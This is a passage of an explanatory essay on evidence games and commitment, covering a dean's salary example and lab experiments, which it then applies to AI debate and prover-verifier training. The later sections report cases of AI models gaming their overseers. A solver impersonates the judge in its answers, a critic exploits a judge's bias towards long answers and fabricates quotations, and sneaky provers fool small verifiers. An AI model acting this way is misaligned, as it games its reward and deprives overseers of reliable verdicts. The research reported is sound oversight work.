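which is 60 or less if $p$ is at least 70%. A dean who believes this pays no more for an acceptance than for silence, so professors have no reason to show one, and the dean never discovers that he is wrong.

The belief is odd because professors with only an acceptance outnumber those with both letters by four to one. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the dean should believe after something he thought would never happen. Hart and colleagues note that this equilibrium passes all the standard tests game theorists use to rule out strange beliefs.

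The dean's average squared error is 294 in the good equilibrium and 594 in the bad one. His best committed rule also gives 294. The value of commitment is therefore zero by the usual definition, but a dean who would otherwise end up in the bad equilibrium would lower his average squared error by 300 by committing.

### How truth-leaning excludes the bad equilibrium

Hart and colleagues' theorem concerns truth-leaning equilibria. To find one, they give an advocate a bonus of ε for showing all his evidence, require every type to do so with probability at least ε, and let ε shrink to zero.

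The dean's game shows why both changes are needed. With only the bonus, the dean could still assume that anyone who showed an acceptance was hiding a rejection, and pay him 42. That is 18 less than he would get by staying silent, and a tiny bonus wouldn't make up the difference.

If the only disclosures were compulsory, a few professors with just an acceptance would show it. But those with both letters could show only their acceptances about nine times as often, which would lower the value of an acceptance to 60. Professors with acceptances would then be indifferent between showing them and staying silent, so this would be an equilibrium. It would approach the bad one as ε shrank.

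With both changes, the professor with only an acceptance is no longer indifferent. Showing it earns him 60 plus the bonus, so he always shows it. There are then too few professors with both letters to bring the value of an acceptance below 90, so the bad equilibrium no longer exists.

The general argument is similar. If an advocate hides some of his evidence despite the bonus, what he shows instead must earn him a strictly higher award than the whole truth would. Any other type able to show his full evidence could also show this alternative, and would prefer to. So only the advocate for whom that full evidence is the whole truth ever shows it, and the judge is right to take it at face value.

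In a truth-leaning equilibrium, nobody passes for a type worth less than himself. The bad equilibrium is not truth-leaning, because the professor worth 102 passes for one worth 60.

A simpler remedy is to assume that the dean keeps the original proportions in mind when he sees an unexpected acceptance. He would then value it at 90, which again rules out the bad equilibrium. Hart and colleagues point out that this remedy doesn't work in every evidence game.

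Hart and colleagues defend truth-leaning on several grounds. People may feel better for telling the truth, some advocates may disclose everything without thinking strategically, and others may attach a document by mistake. Researchers who study disclosure in accounting and finance often find several equilibria and choose among them by their own criteria, and Hart and colleagues find that the chosen equilibria are all truth-leaning. This finding makes truth-leaning a good summary of what economists consider reasonable, but it is weak evidence about how deans and professors behave.

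The assumption also requires that when an advocate makes a mistake, he reveals all his evidence, not just the flattering part. The dean's suspicion could be justified if professors with both letters often mislaid the rejection and sent only the acceptance, but they would have to do this more than nine times as often as professors with only an acceptance sent theirs.

### When a town doesn't listen to its residents

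Ben-Porath and colleagues find a second kind of bad equilibrium when some types want the judge's estimate to be high and others want it low. With Dye evidence, if supporters who show no proof would be worth more to the judge than opponents who show no proof, the game between the judge and a single advocate has exactly two equilibrium outcomes. The judge believes an advocate's claim about which side he is on in one outcome and ignores it in the other. Otherwise, the only equilibrium outcome is the one in which the judge ignores such claims.

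The hospital example has both equilibria. In the good one, the town believes residents who say which side they are on, and counts those without proof as 5/3 or −5/3.

In the bad equilibrium, the town treats these claims as empty talk. It counts everyone who shows no proof as 0, the average value of residents who have none. A supporter who can prove a benefit of 1 now shows his proof, since 1 is better than 0, and an opponent who can prove −1 does the same. The town sees more proof than in the good equilibrium, where these residents hid theirs, but it knows less because it can no longer tell which side the half of the population without proof is on.

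| Two residents | Town's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No information | 0 |
| Bad equilibrium | 0.81 |
| Good equilibrium | 1.13 |
| Complete information | 1.25 |

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that when there is an equilibrium in which the judge believes the claims, he always prefers it. Their theorem on commitment uses that equilibrium.

If residents had even a slight preference for honesty, the bad equilibrium would break down here too. When the town ignores what residents say, a supporter loses nothing by admitting that he is one, so residents would tell the truth. Their claims would then be informative, and the town would want to start listening.

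### What announcing the rule settles

A dean who can commit doesn't need these arguments about beliefs. He announces a salary of 90 for an acceptance shown alone and 50 for anything else. A professor with an acceptance then only has to compare 90 with 50. Some professors with rejections may be indifferent between showing them and staying silent, but the dean pays them 50 either way.

If the dean thinks he will end up in the bad equilibrium with probability $q$ without commitment, announcing the rule reduces his expected squared error by $300q$. Even if $q$ is only 10%, the reduction is 30, about a tenth of the error in the good equilibrium. The usual value of commitment leaves out this benefit because it is calculated as if the judge were sure to get the best equilibrium without committing.

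The town can do the same by announcing that it will count a supporter without proof as 5/3 and an opponent without proof as −5/3. Both groups then want to say truthfully which side they are on, without having to guess whether the town will take their statements into account.

Commitment fixes how the judge will respond, but the advocates may still have several equally good replies to his rule. The usual convention is that they choose the reply that is best for the judge, so the comparison assumes in his favor whenever more than one outcome is possible, both with and without commitment.

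The judge can often break a tie at a small loss. If the university with the instrument offers 1.01 in cash instead of 1, the researcher who was indifferent strictly prefers the money, and the university's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.495.

A judge without commitment can't always count on the good equilibrium. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, study a designer who commits to a rule for workers. When workers simply report their types, there are two equilibria, and in both, every worker's plan is best whatever the others do. One gives the outcome the designer wants, and the other gives the best outcome for the workers. The paper shows that every robust rule has the same weakness.

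They then tested in the laboratory whether wording could help. Their two-by-two experiment varied whether the rule was direct or extended and whether the messages made a false report an implicit or an explicit lie. When a false report was an explicit lie, participants moved away from the workers' preferred outcome and towards truthful reports. The designer's payoff rose with little loss of efficiency. The designer needed the workers' dislike of lying to get the outcome he wanted, even though he could commit to a rule.

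### Advocates who dislike hiding evidence

Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, report the most direct test of the equivalence between the two orders of play. They had people play a simple evidence game in the laboratory, with and without commitment. The outcomes differed, contrary to the theory, and commitment was valuable. They also show theoretically that advocates' aversion to lying can explain the results.

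An advocate who dislikes lying may show bad evidence even though it lowers his award. This undermines the argument that the dean could gain nothing by rewarding professors for revealing their rejection letters. That argument assumed that a professor would show his letter only if he earned at least as much as he would by staying silent. If he dislikes hiding the letter, he will show it for somewhat less than that, which the dean prefers.

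The size of this effect in the dean's original game depends on how strong the aversion is. Suppose half of the professors with rejections dislike hiding them as much as losing 10 in salary. They still hide them from a dean who hasn't committed, because he would pay them 30 if they showed a rejection and 50 if they showed nothing. His average squared error remains 150.

A dean who can commit offers $x$ for silence and $x-10$ for a rejection, which is just enough to persuade the averse professors to show their letters. His error is then

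$$0.50\,(60-x)^2 + 0.125\,(30-x)^2 + 0.125\,(40-x)^2.$$

The last term is for the averse professors, who are worth 30 and get $x-10$. The error is lowest, at about 110, when $x$ is about 51.7. The dean needs to commit to this rule, because once he sees a rejection he would rather pay 30 than the 41.7 he promised.

If the averse professors would give up more than 24 in pay to avoid hiding evidence, the dean again gains nothing from committing. These professors then show their rejections even to a dean who will pay them 30. The professors who stay silent are worth 54 on average, and the dean's error is 90 with or without commitment.

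If advocates have a vanishingly small preference for disclosure, it selects the equilibrium that matches the best committed rule. A moderate preference gives the judge a reason to commit, and a strong one makes advocates disclose whether or not he commits.

Bates White, an economic consulting firm, reports in a summary of Osun and Ozbay's paper that commitment helped judges evaluate advocates more accurately and raised the advocates' overall reward. In the dean's game, aversion to hiding evidence explains only the gain in accuracy. The average salary is 60 both under the best committed rule and in the equilibrium without commitment, because the dean's salaries are right on average in each case. If Osun and Ozbay's judges had similar payoffs, something else must have raised the advocates' reward, perhaps mistakes by judges who hadn't committed.

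Osun and Ozbay find that advocates disclose more than they should if they cared only about their award, and *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In its experiment, the advocate chose what to show from a larger pool of evidence. The paper finds that some advocates are "deception averse" and communicate more than the theory predicts.

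An advocate can mislead a judge by concealing evidence, which means showing less than he could, or by selecting it, which means showing the most flattering pieces. Farina and colleagues' experiment separates the two. A job applicant who has ten references and may send up to three can send three and still mislead the employer by choosing his best. The theory's main predictions held up, and Farina and colleagues conclude that selection often distorts communication more than concealment does. A judge who faces selection has to discount the evidence he sees as well as interpret what is missing.

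### Judges who misread silence

The analysis so far assumes that the judge understands what silence means. In a laboratory disclosure game, Jin, Luca and Martin found that people in the judge's role were not sceptical enough of silence, so they rated those who withheld information too highly.

In the dean's game, how much this mistake hurts the dean depends on how common evidence is. Suppose the dean assumes that silent professors have no news and pays them 60. The table compares him with a dean who draws the right inference, both when half of professors have news and when 90% do. In both cases the news is equally likely to be good or bad.

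| Professors with news | Right salary for silence | Error at the right salary | Error if silence pays 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 150 | 225 |
| 90% | about 35 | 74 | 405 |

As evidence becomes more common, a dean who understands what silence implies makes fewer errors, while a naive dean makes more. When 90% of professors have news, the naive dean pays most of the silent ones twice what they are worth. Smaller misunderstandings are much less harmful. If half of professors have news and the dean pays 55 for silence, his error is only about 19 above the minimum.

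A judge can also misread the evidence an advocate shows. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example with two aspects, a judge who forgot that he was seeing the better one would accept anyone who showed a value of at least 1/2, and would be wrong 1/4 of the time instead of 1/6.

In the theorems, the best rule is credible because a judge would want to follow it anyway, but this assumes he draws the right inferences. A naive dean bound by a rule that pays 50 for silence would think he was underpaying professors who had done nothing wrong. He would want to pay them 60, so the rule would help him only if it were binding. For him, the value of commitment is 75 when half of professors have news and about 331 when 90% do, even though the game satisfies every condition of Hart and colleagues' theorem.

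But the power to commit isn't enough, because a dean who misunderstands silence and writes his own rule will set silent professors' pay at 60. The rule has to come from someone who understands the problem better, or from experience. For instance, the dean could keep records of what silent professors turned out to be worth and pay the average, without needing a theory of why they were silent.

Other experiments suggest that people do use evidence, though not always as equilibrium theory describes. In *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet study games that they represent as graphs, with an arrow from one type to another if the first would like the judge to take him for the second. In the dean's game, every arrow runs from a less valuable type to a more valuable one, so the graph has no cycle. The graph for the earlier example of the manager and the new employee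 does have a cycle, because each type wants the manager to take him for the other.

Without a cycle, a judge can respond to a vague message by assuming it came from the type that others have least reason to imitate, but with a cycle there may be no such type. In Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's experiment, judges did better without a cycle and advocates did better with one. Advocates whose interests matched the judge's disclosed everything, while the others sent vague messages. The data largely fit a model in which players eliminate obviously bad strategies step by step, without reaching a full equilibrium.

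Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, test games based on Glazer and Rubinstein's two models. An advocate makes a claim about two aspects, only one of which can be verified. The three treatments are no verification, verification of an aspect the judge chooses, and verification of an aspect the advocate chooses. In theory, the judge can do as well without commitment as with it, but only in some of the equilibria. Evidence helped the judges, and results differed significantly depending on whether the judge or the advocate controlled verification.

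None of these experiments isolates the benefit of a written rule to a judge who misreads silence. Osun and Ozbay come closest, because they compare judges with and without commitment. But the judges in their experiment set their own rules, and Osun and Ozbay's proposed explanation concerns the advocates' aversion to lying. A more direct test would use computerised advocates that hide evidence whenever they gain by it. It would compare judges who decide each case as they see fit with judges who must follow a rule that someone else has worked out correctly.

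## Is training an AI judge a form of commitment?

AI developers already train computer programs to act as advocates. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. This verdict is the debaters' training reward, so training reinforces whatever arguments win. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

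Debate is meant to let a judge supervise AI systems that know more than the judge does. It depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this claim is true, both debaters will be truthful in every equilibrium, and that training will find such an equilibrium and stay there.

In Irving and colleagues' one experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them, so this was an evidence game. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if what the debaters reveal in this way can't be a lie.

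### Frozen, retrained and anticipating judges

A trained judge is a function that turns a debate into a verdict. As long as nobody changes its parameters, it is a decision rule. Its place in the order of play depends on how developers train it:

- They may freeze the judge while the debaters train. The judge then moves first, and the debaters learn whatever it rewards.
- They may retrain the judge repeatedly on the debaters' latest output. This approximates a judge without commitment, who responds as well as he can to what advocates are actually doing.
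- They may choose the rule that will do best once the debaters have adapted to it. Only this anticipating judge corresponds to the committed judge of the theory.

A dean's promise works only if professors believe it. A frozen judge has the advantage of not needing to be believed, because debaters that learn from rewards adapt to the rewards they get. The frozen rule may still be a bad one.

Suppose a developer trains an AI judge to set the dean's salaries, using old cases in which every professor disclosed everything. The judge learns to pay 90 for an acceptance, 60 for silence and 30 for a rejection. The developer then freezes the judge and trains AI advocates to get the professors high salaries. Advocates for professors with rejections learn to stop showing the rejection letter, because silence pays 60 and the letter only 30.

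| Judge | Salary for silence | What rejected professors' advocates do | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest cases, advocates still honest | 60 | Show the letter | 0 |
| Same judge, frozen, after advocates adapt | 60 | Stay silent | 225 |
| Retrained once on the new cases | 50 | Stay silent | 150 |
| Best committed rule | 50 | Stay silent | 150 |

After one round of retraining, the judge learns that silent professors are worth 50 on average. Advocates still prefer 50 to 30, so further rounds change nothing. Hart and colleagues' theorem implies that no committed rule does better, so the judge has reached the best rule without anyone having to anticipate how the advocates would adapt.

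This assumes that the judge still pays 30 for a rejection letter, although the new cases contain none. If retraining on the new cases alone happened to leave it paying 55 for a letter, advocates would start showing letters again. The next round of training would then lead the judge to pay 60 for silence and 30 for a letter, and its error would return to 225. Keeping the old cases in the training data prevents this but makes the judge pay too much for silence. With equal numbers of old and new cases, it pays 54 for silence and its error is 162.

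A frozen language model can be less naive than this judge, because it can reason about why an advocate has sent nothing, and a developer can tell it what to expect. But its beliefs about the advocates may become outdated as the advocates train.

### When retraining misses the best rule

A judge that stops changing when retrained may not have found the best rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

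Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that result when the rule $\theta$ is in use, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the rule's loss on a case $z$. A stable rule $\theta_S$ and an optimal rule $\theta_O$ satisfy

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \; E_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_\theta \; E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable rule has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal rule has the lowest loss when each rule is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce. If retraining converges, the judge's rule is stable, while a judge that anticipates how the data will respond aims for the optimal rule. Neither property implies the other in general, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

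In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster sees a signal $x$, which is 1 or −1, and predicts that a coin will land heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, so it depends partly on the forecast. Repeated retraining leads to $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but expected squared error is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, retraining gives $\theta = 0.25$ and the optimum is 0.33. The optimal forecaster is overconfident, but his more extreme forecasts make the coin easier to predict, and his expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 under retraining.

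In the class of games that Hart and colleagues study, at least one rule is both stable and optimal. In Frankel and Kartik's example of inflated scores, however, the stable weight is 0.68 and the optimal weight is 0.59. A judge that starts by taking scores at face value and then retrains repeatedly goes through weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61 on its way to 0.68. The difference between the stable and optimal weights is small in this example, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable rules can be far from optimal.

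Retraining may also never converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount) and the data respond gradually enough to changes in the rule, but it may not if any of these conditions fails. In evidence games, advocates often respond abruptly, because a slight change in awards can make them all switch to different evidence.

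This can happen in the earlier example with three equally likely types worth 0, 2 and 3, where the type worth 0 can pass for either of the others. A judge trained on honest cases awards each type its value. The worthless type then imitates the type worth 3, so retraining lowers the award for that type's evidence to 1.5. The worthless type switches to imitating the type worth 2, so retraining lowers the award for that type's evidence to 1 and raises the award for the other type's evidence back to 3. The worthless type then switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The judge's average squared error alternates between about 2.1 and 3.3, while a judge committed to awarding everyone 5/3 has an average squared error of about 1.6.

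If the developer instead retrains the judge on all past rounds, weighted equally, the cycle dies out. In the long run, the worthless type imitates the type worth 3 about four times as often as it imitates the type worth 2, and both awards approach 5/3. Game theorists call this kind of learning fictitious play.

### Which side should move first?

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) directly examines the order of play in AI training. A verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question that it can't solve alone. A more powerful but untrusted prover sends it a message, always with the goal of getting it to answer yes. In a good protocol, some prover can convince the verifier whenever the right answer is yes, and no prover can when the right answer is no.

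The paper compares eight orders of play, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the question becomes known. They fall into four groups:

| Order | Is a good protocol always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses before the prover and before the question is known | Yes | Yes |
| Both choose at once, before the question is known | Yes | No, the verifier may ignore the prover |
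| Prover chooses, then the verifier, then the question becomes known | No | No, the prover may reveal nothing |
| Verifier chooses after the question is known | No | No, the verifier can adopt the strategy of always giving that answer |

When the prover goes first, it commits to a way of sending messages, like the prosecutor who designs an investigation. The verifier then makes the best use of whatever the messages reveal. The prover's loss is especially high when the verifier is confident that the answer is no, so the prover does best by revealing nothing.

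Anil and colleagues also show that every equilibrium when the verifier moves first is still an equilibrium when both players choose at once. The value of commitment, in the sense used for the dean, is therefore zero in this game. Moving first only rules out equilibria such as the one in which the verifier ignores the prover, much as the dean ruled out his bad equilibrium by announcing salaries.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that this correspondence between equilibria and good protocols holds only if the players' strategies are restricted. They restore it by letting the players exchange several messages and judging both by their worst-case performance instead of their average. A pair of strategies is then a valid proof system, with some errors allowed, exactly when it is approximately an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier moves first.

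Anil and colleagues test their approach on two small tasks. The first is an evidence game. The prover sees a 0 or a 1 and can send a proof of it or one of several meaningless symbols, but not a false proof. The prover wants the verifier to say 1. They prove that if both players learn simultaneously by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters in small steps, the prover learns to send a proof whenever it sees a 1, and the verifier learns to say 1 only when it receives that proof. The verifier thus learns to be sceptical, like the buyer in Milgrom's model. If the prover moves first, it learns to send only meaningless symbols.

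In the second task, the verifier must identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image but can look at only part of the image, and the prover tells it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or searched directly for the most persuasive messages. In both tasks, the frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones. A verifier trained alongside a helpful prover accepted every false claim. (The tables label these figures precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The text also calls them specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

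The helpfully trained verifier has the same weakness as the AI judge in the dean's example, which learned from honest cases and failed once the advocates adapted. Anil and colleagues trained the successful verifier by updating it and the prover alternately, so it wasn't an anticipating judge. They alternated the updates because working out how the prover will respond to each change in the verifier often takes too much computation.

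### Retraining a verifier on the cheats

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, scaled this approach up to language models from the GPT-4 family solving grade-school mathematics problems. Each round has two phases:

1. They train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
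2. They freeze the verifier and train a larger prover in two roles. In its helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

Within each round, the verifier moves first, because it is frozen while the prover adapts to it. But between rounds it learns from what earlier provers did, without anticipating what the next one will do. It is therefore a retrained judge, even though Kirchner and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about a verifier that moves first and anticipates the response. They train the verifier on a mixture of past provers, which resembles the averaging that ended the cycle among the three types, but they don't prove that their training converges.

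The verifiers became harder to fool. After the initial round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three could still fool verifiers a thousandth of its size until the fifth and last round. Verifiers smaller than that made training unstable. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

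They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to an advocate who just wants a high award. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then added its output to the verifier's training data. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall that low in later rounds. Retraining the verifier therefore helped against this kind of advocate too, but every round needed problems with known answers.

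An anticipating judge needs a different kind of update. If the judge's rule is $\theta$ and the advocates respond with $a(\theta)$, the judge's loss $L$ changes with the rule in two ways:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\theta}.$$

Changing the judge's decision rule has a direct effect, which takes the advocates' behaviour as given, and an indirect effect through changes in that behaviour. Retraining the judge accounts only for the direct effect. At the stable weight on inflated scores, the direct effect of a small change is zero, but the indirect effect makes a lower weight better.

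Hammond and Adam-Day describe a training method that uses both terms. The verifier learns much more slowly than the prover, so the prover has nearly finished adapting to each new version of the verifier. Under suitable conditions the method converges to a local equilibrium with the verifier as leader, but the exact calculation is intractable for large networks.

Hammond and Adam-Day used a simpler method in their own language-model experiment. GPT-4o provers helped GPT-4o-mini verifiers check Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. Over eight rounds, they retrained both sides on all earlier exchanges. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone, and the best two improved accuracy by around 11%. In the debate version, the verifier became too reluctant to accept programs, because the training data included only exchanges in which it had guessed correctly. Replacing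 its guess with the true answer some of the time during training largely fixed this. The experiment shows that verifiers can learn from untrusted provers, but it doesn't measure what a verifier would gain by anticipating them.

### Debating before a frozen judge

Much of the research on debate trains only the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this training makes judges more accurate. Hammond and Adam-Day note that the same paper found no such improvement when the judge heard only one side.

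Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show what can go wrong with a frozen judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge sees only a proposed solution and decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, a critic first argues that the solution is wrong, and the critic's reward is 1 minus the solver's. The same model plays both solver and critic. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure performance.

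| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Frozen judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answer | 77.3% |

More importantly, without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak while its rewards kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the solver kept its peak accuracy.

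Both versions used the same judge, so the improvement came from giving it better evidence, much as in Milgrom and Roberts' argument about naive judges. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic had to train alongside the solver, since frozen critics performed no better than the baseline.

The critic could exploit the frozen judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. With an even weaker judge, the critic fabricated quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Adding a rebuttal by the solver made that judge more reliable. According to Kenton and colleagues, concurrent work by Wells and colleagues found that debate training raised the solver's accuracy, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with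 spurious objections.

Whether a judge can use a critic may depend on the abilities of both. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems without training any of them. In three pairs, debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts, mostly by making it accept fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation of why the results differed as a hypothesis.

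### Do the theorems apply to AI judges?

The theorems concern advocates who have fixed evidence and respond perfectly to the judge. Applying them to AI judges is an inference, not a published result.

Evidence games assume that advocates can't show evidence they don't have. The theory can still cover some of the false but sound-looking arguments that language models can produce, because it defines a piece of evidence by who could have produced it. Suppose a fifth of the professors with rejections can freely fake an acceptance. They are in the same position as professors who have one letter of each kind. The dean pays 80 for an acceptance, the average value of those who show one, and about 51 for silence, and he still gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance.

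This reasoning doesn't cover cases where faking takes effort and advocates put in more of it when the reward is higher. Those cases resemble Frankel and Kartik's model, where commitment helps. The reasoning also assumes that the dean knows how common fakes are. Training may make debaters better at faking, so the meaning of an argument can change while the judge is learning to interpret it.

A false argument may also be too hard to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who breaks a problem into many smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, so that neither debater can feasibly work out which. The opponent knows there is an error but can't point to it. The paper proposes a protocol in which the opponent instead estimates probabilities for the claims. In terms of evidence games, a proof exists but nobody can produce it, so an analysis should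 count only the proofs that debaters can find.

The closest result for debaters arguing about the same question is the earlier sketch of an argument about two opponents and two verdicts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the two sides' rewards add up to 1, apart from penalties for length and format. One model plays both sides, so each should have a fair idea of what the other can argue. The sketch suggests that commitment would add little or nothing if both played optimally. In Elasky and colleagues' format, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. If developers trained debaters this way, a judge could punish both sides at once, as in the lawsuit where the threat of fines made commitment valuable.

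The results showing no gain from commitment also assume that an unbound judge draws the right inferences, but AI judges make systematic mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the further weakness stated in its title. Retraining can correct mistakes if the developer knows the right answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. A developer can still train the judge on questions with known answers and hope that what it learns carries over, or freeze the judge and change the debate, for example by adding a critic or a word limit.

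Finally, training may stop before the debaters respond optimally. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that optimal debaters might never lie, but even strong human debaters make mistakes, such as misreading the text they are arguing about. Even the guarantee that committing to the best rule never leaves the judge worse off assumes that advocates respond optimally and break ties in his favour, and debaters trained by trial and error have no reason to break ties that way.

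Ties matter most in the games covered by Hancart's theorem, where commitment helps only if the judge's payoff can drop abruptly near the best rule. A trained judge will only approximate that rule, and if it errs slightly in the wrong direction, it can lose the whole gain, just as the university could by offering slightly too little cash. Small errors matter less when the judge is choosing how much weight to put on inflated scores. Advocates adjust their effort gradually in that case, so an AI judge that uses a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.59 still gets most of the benefit of commitment.
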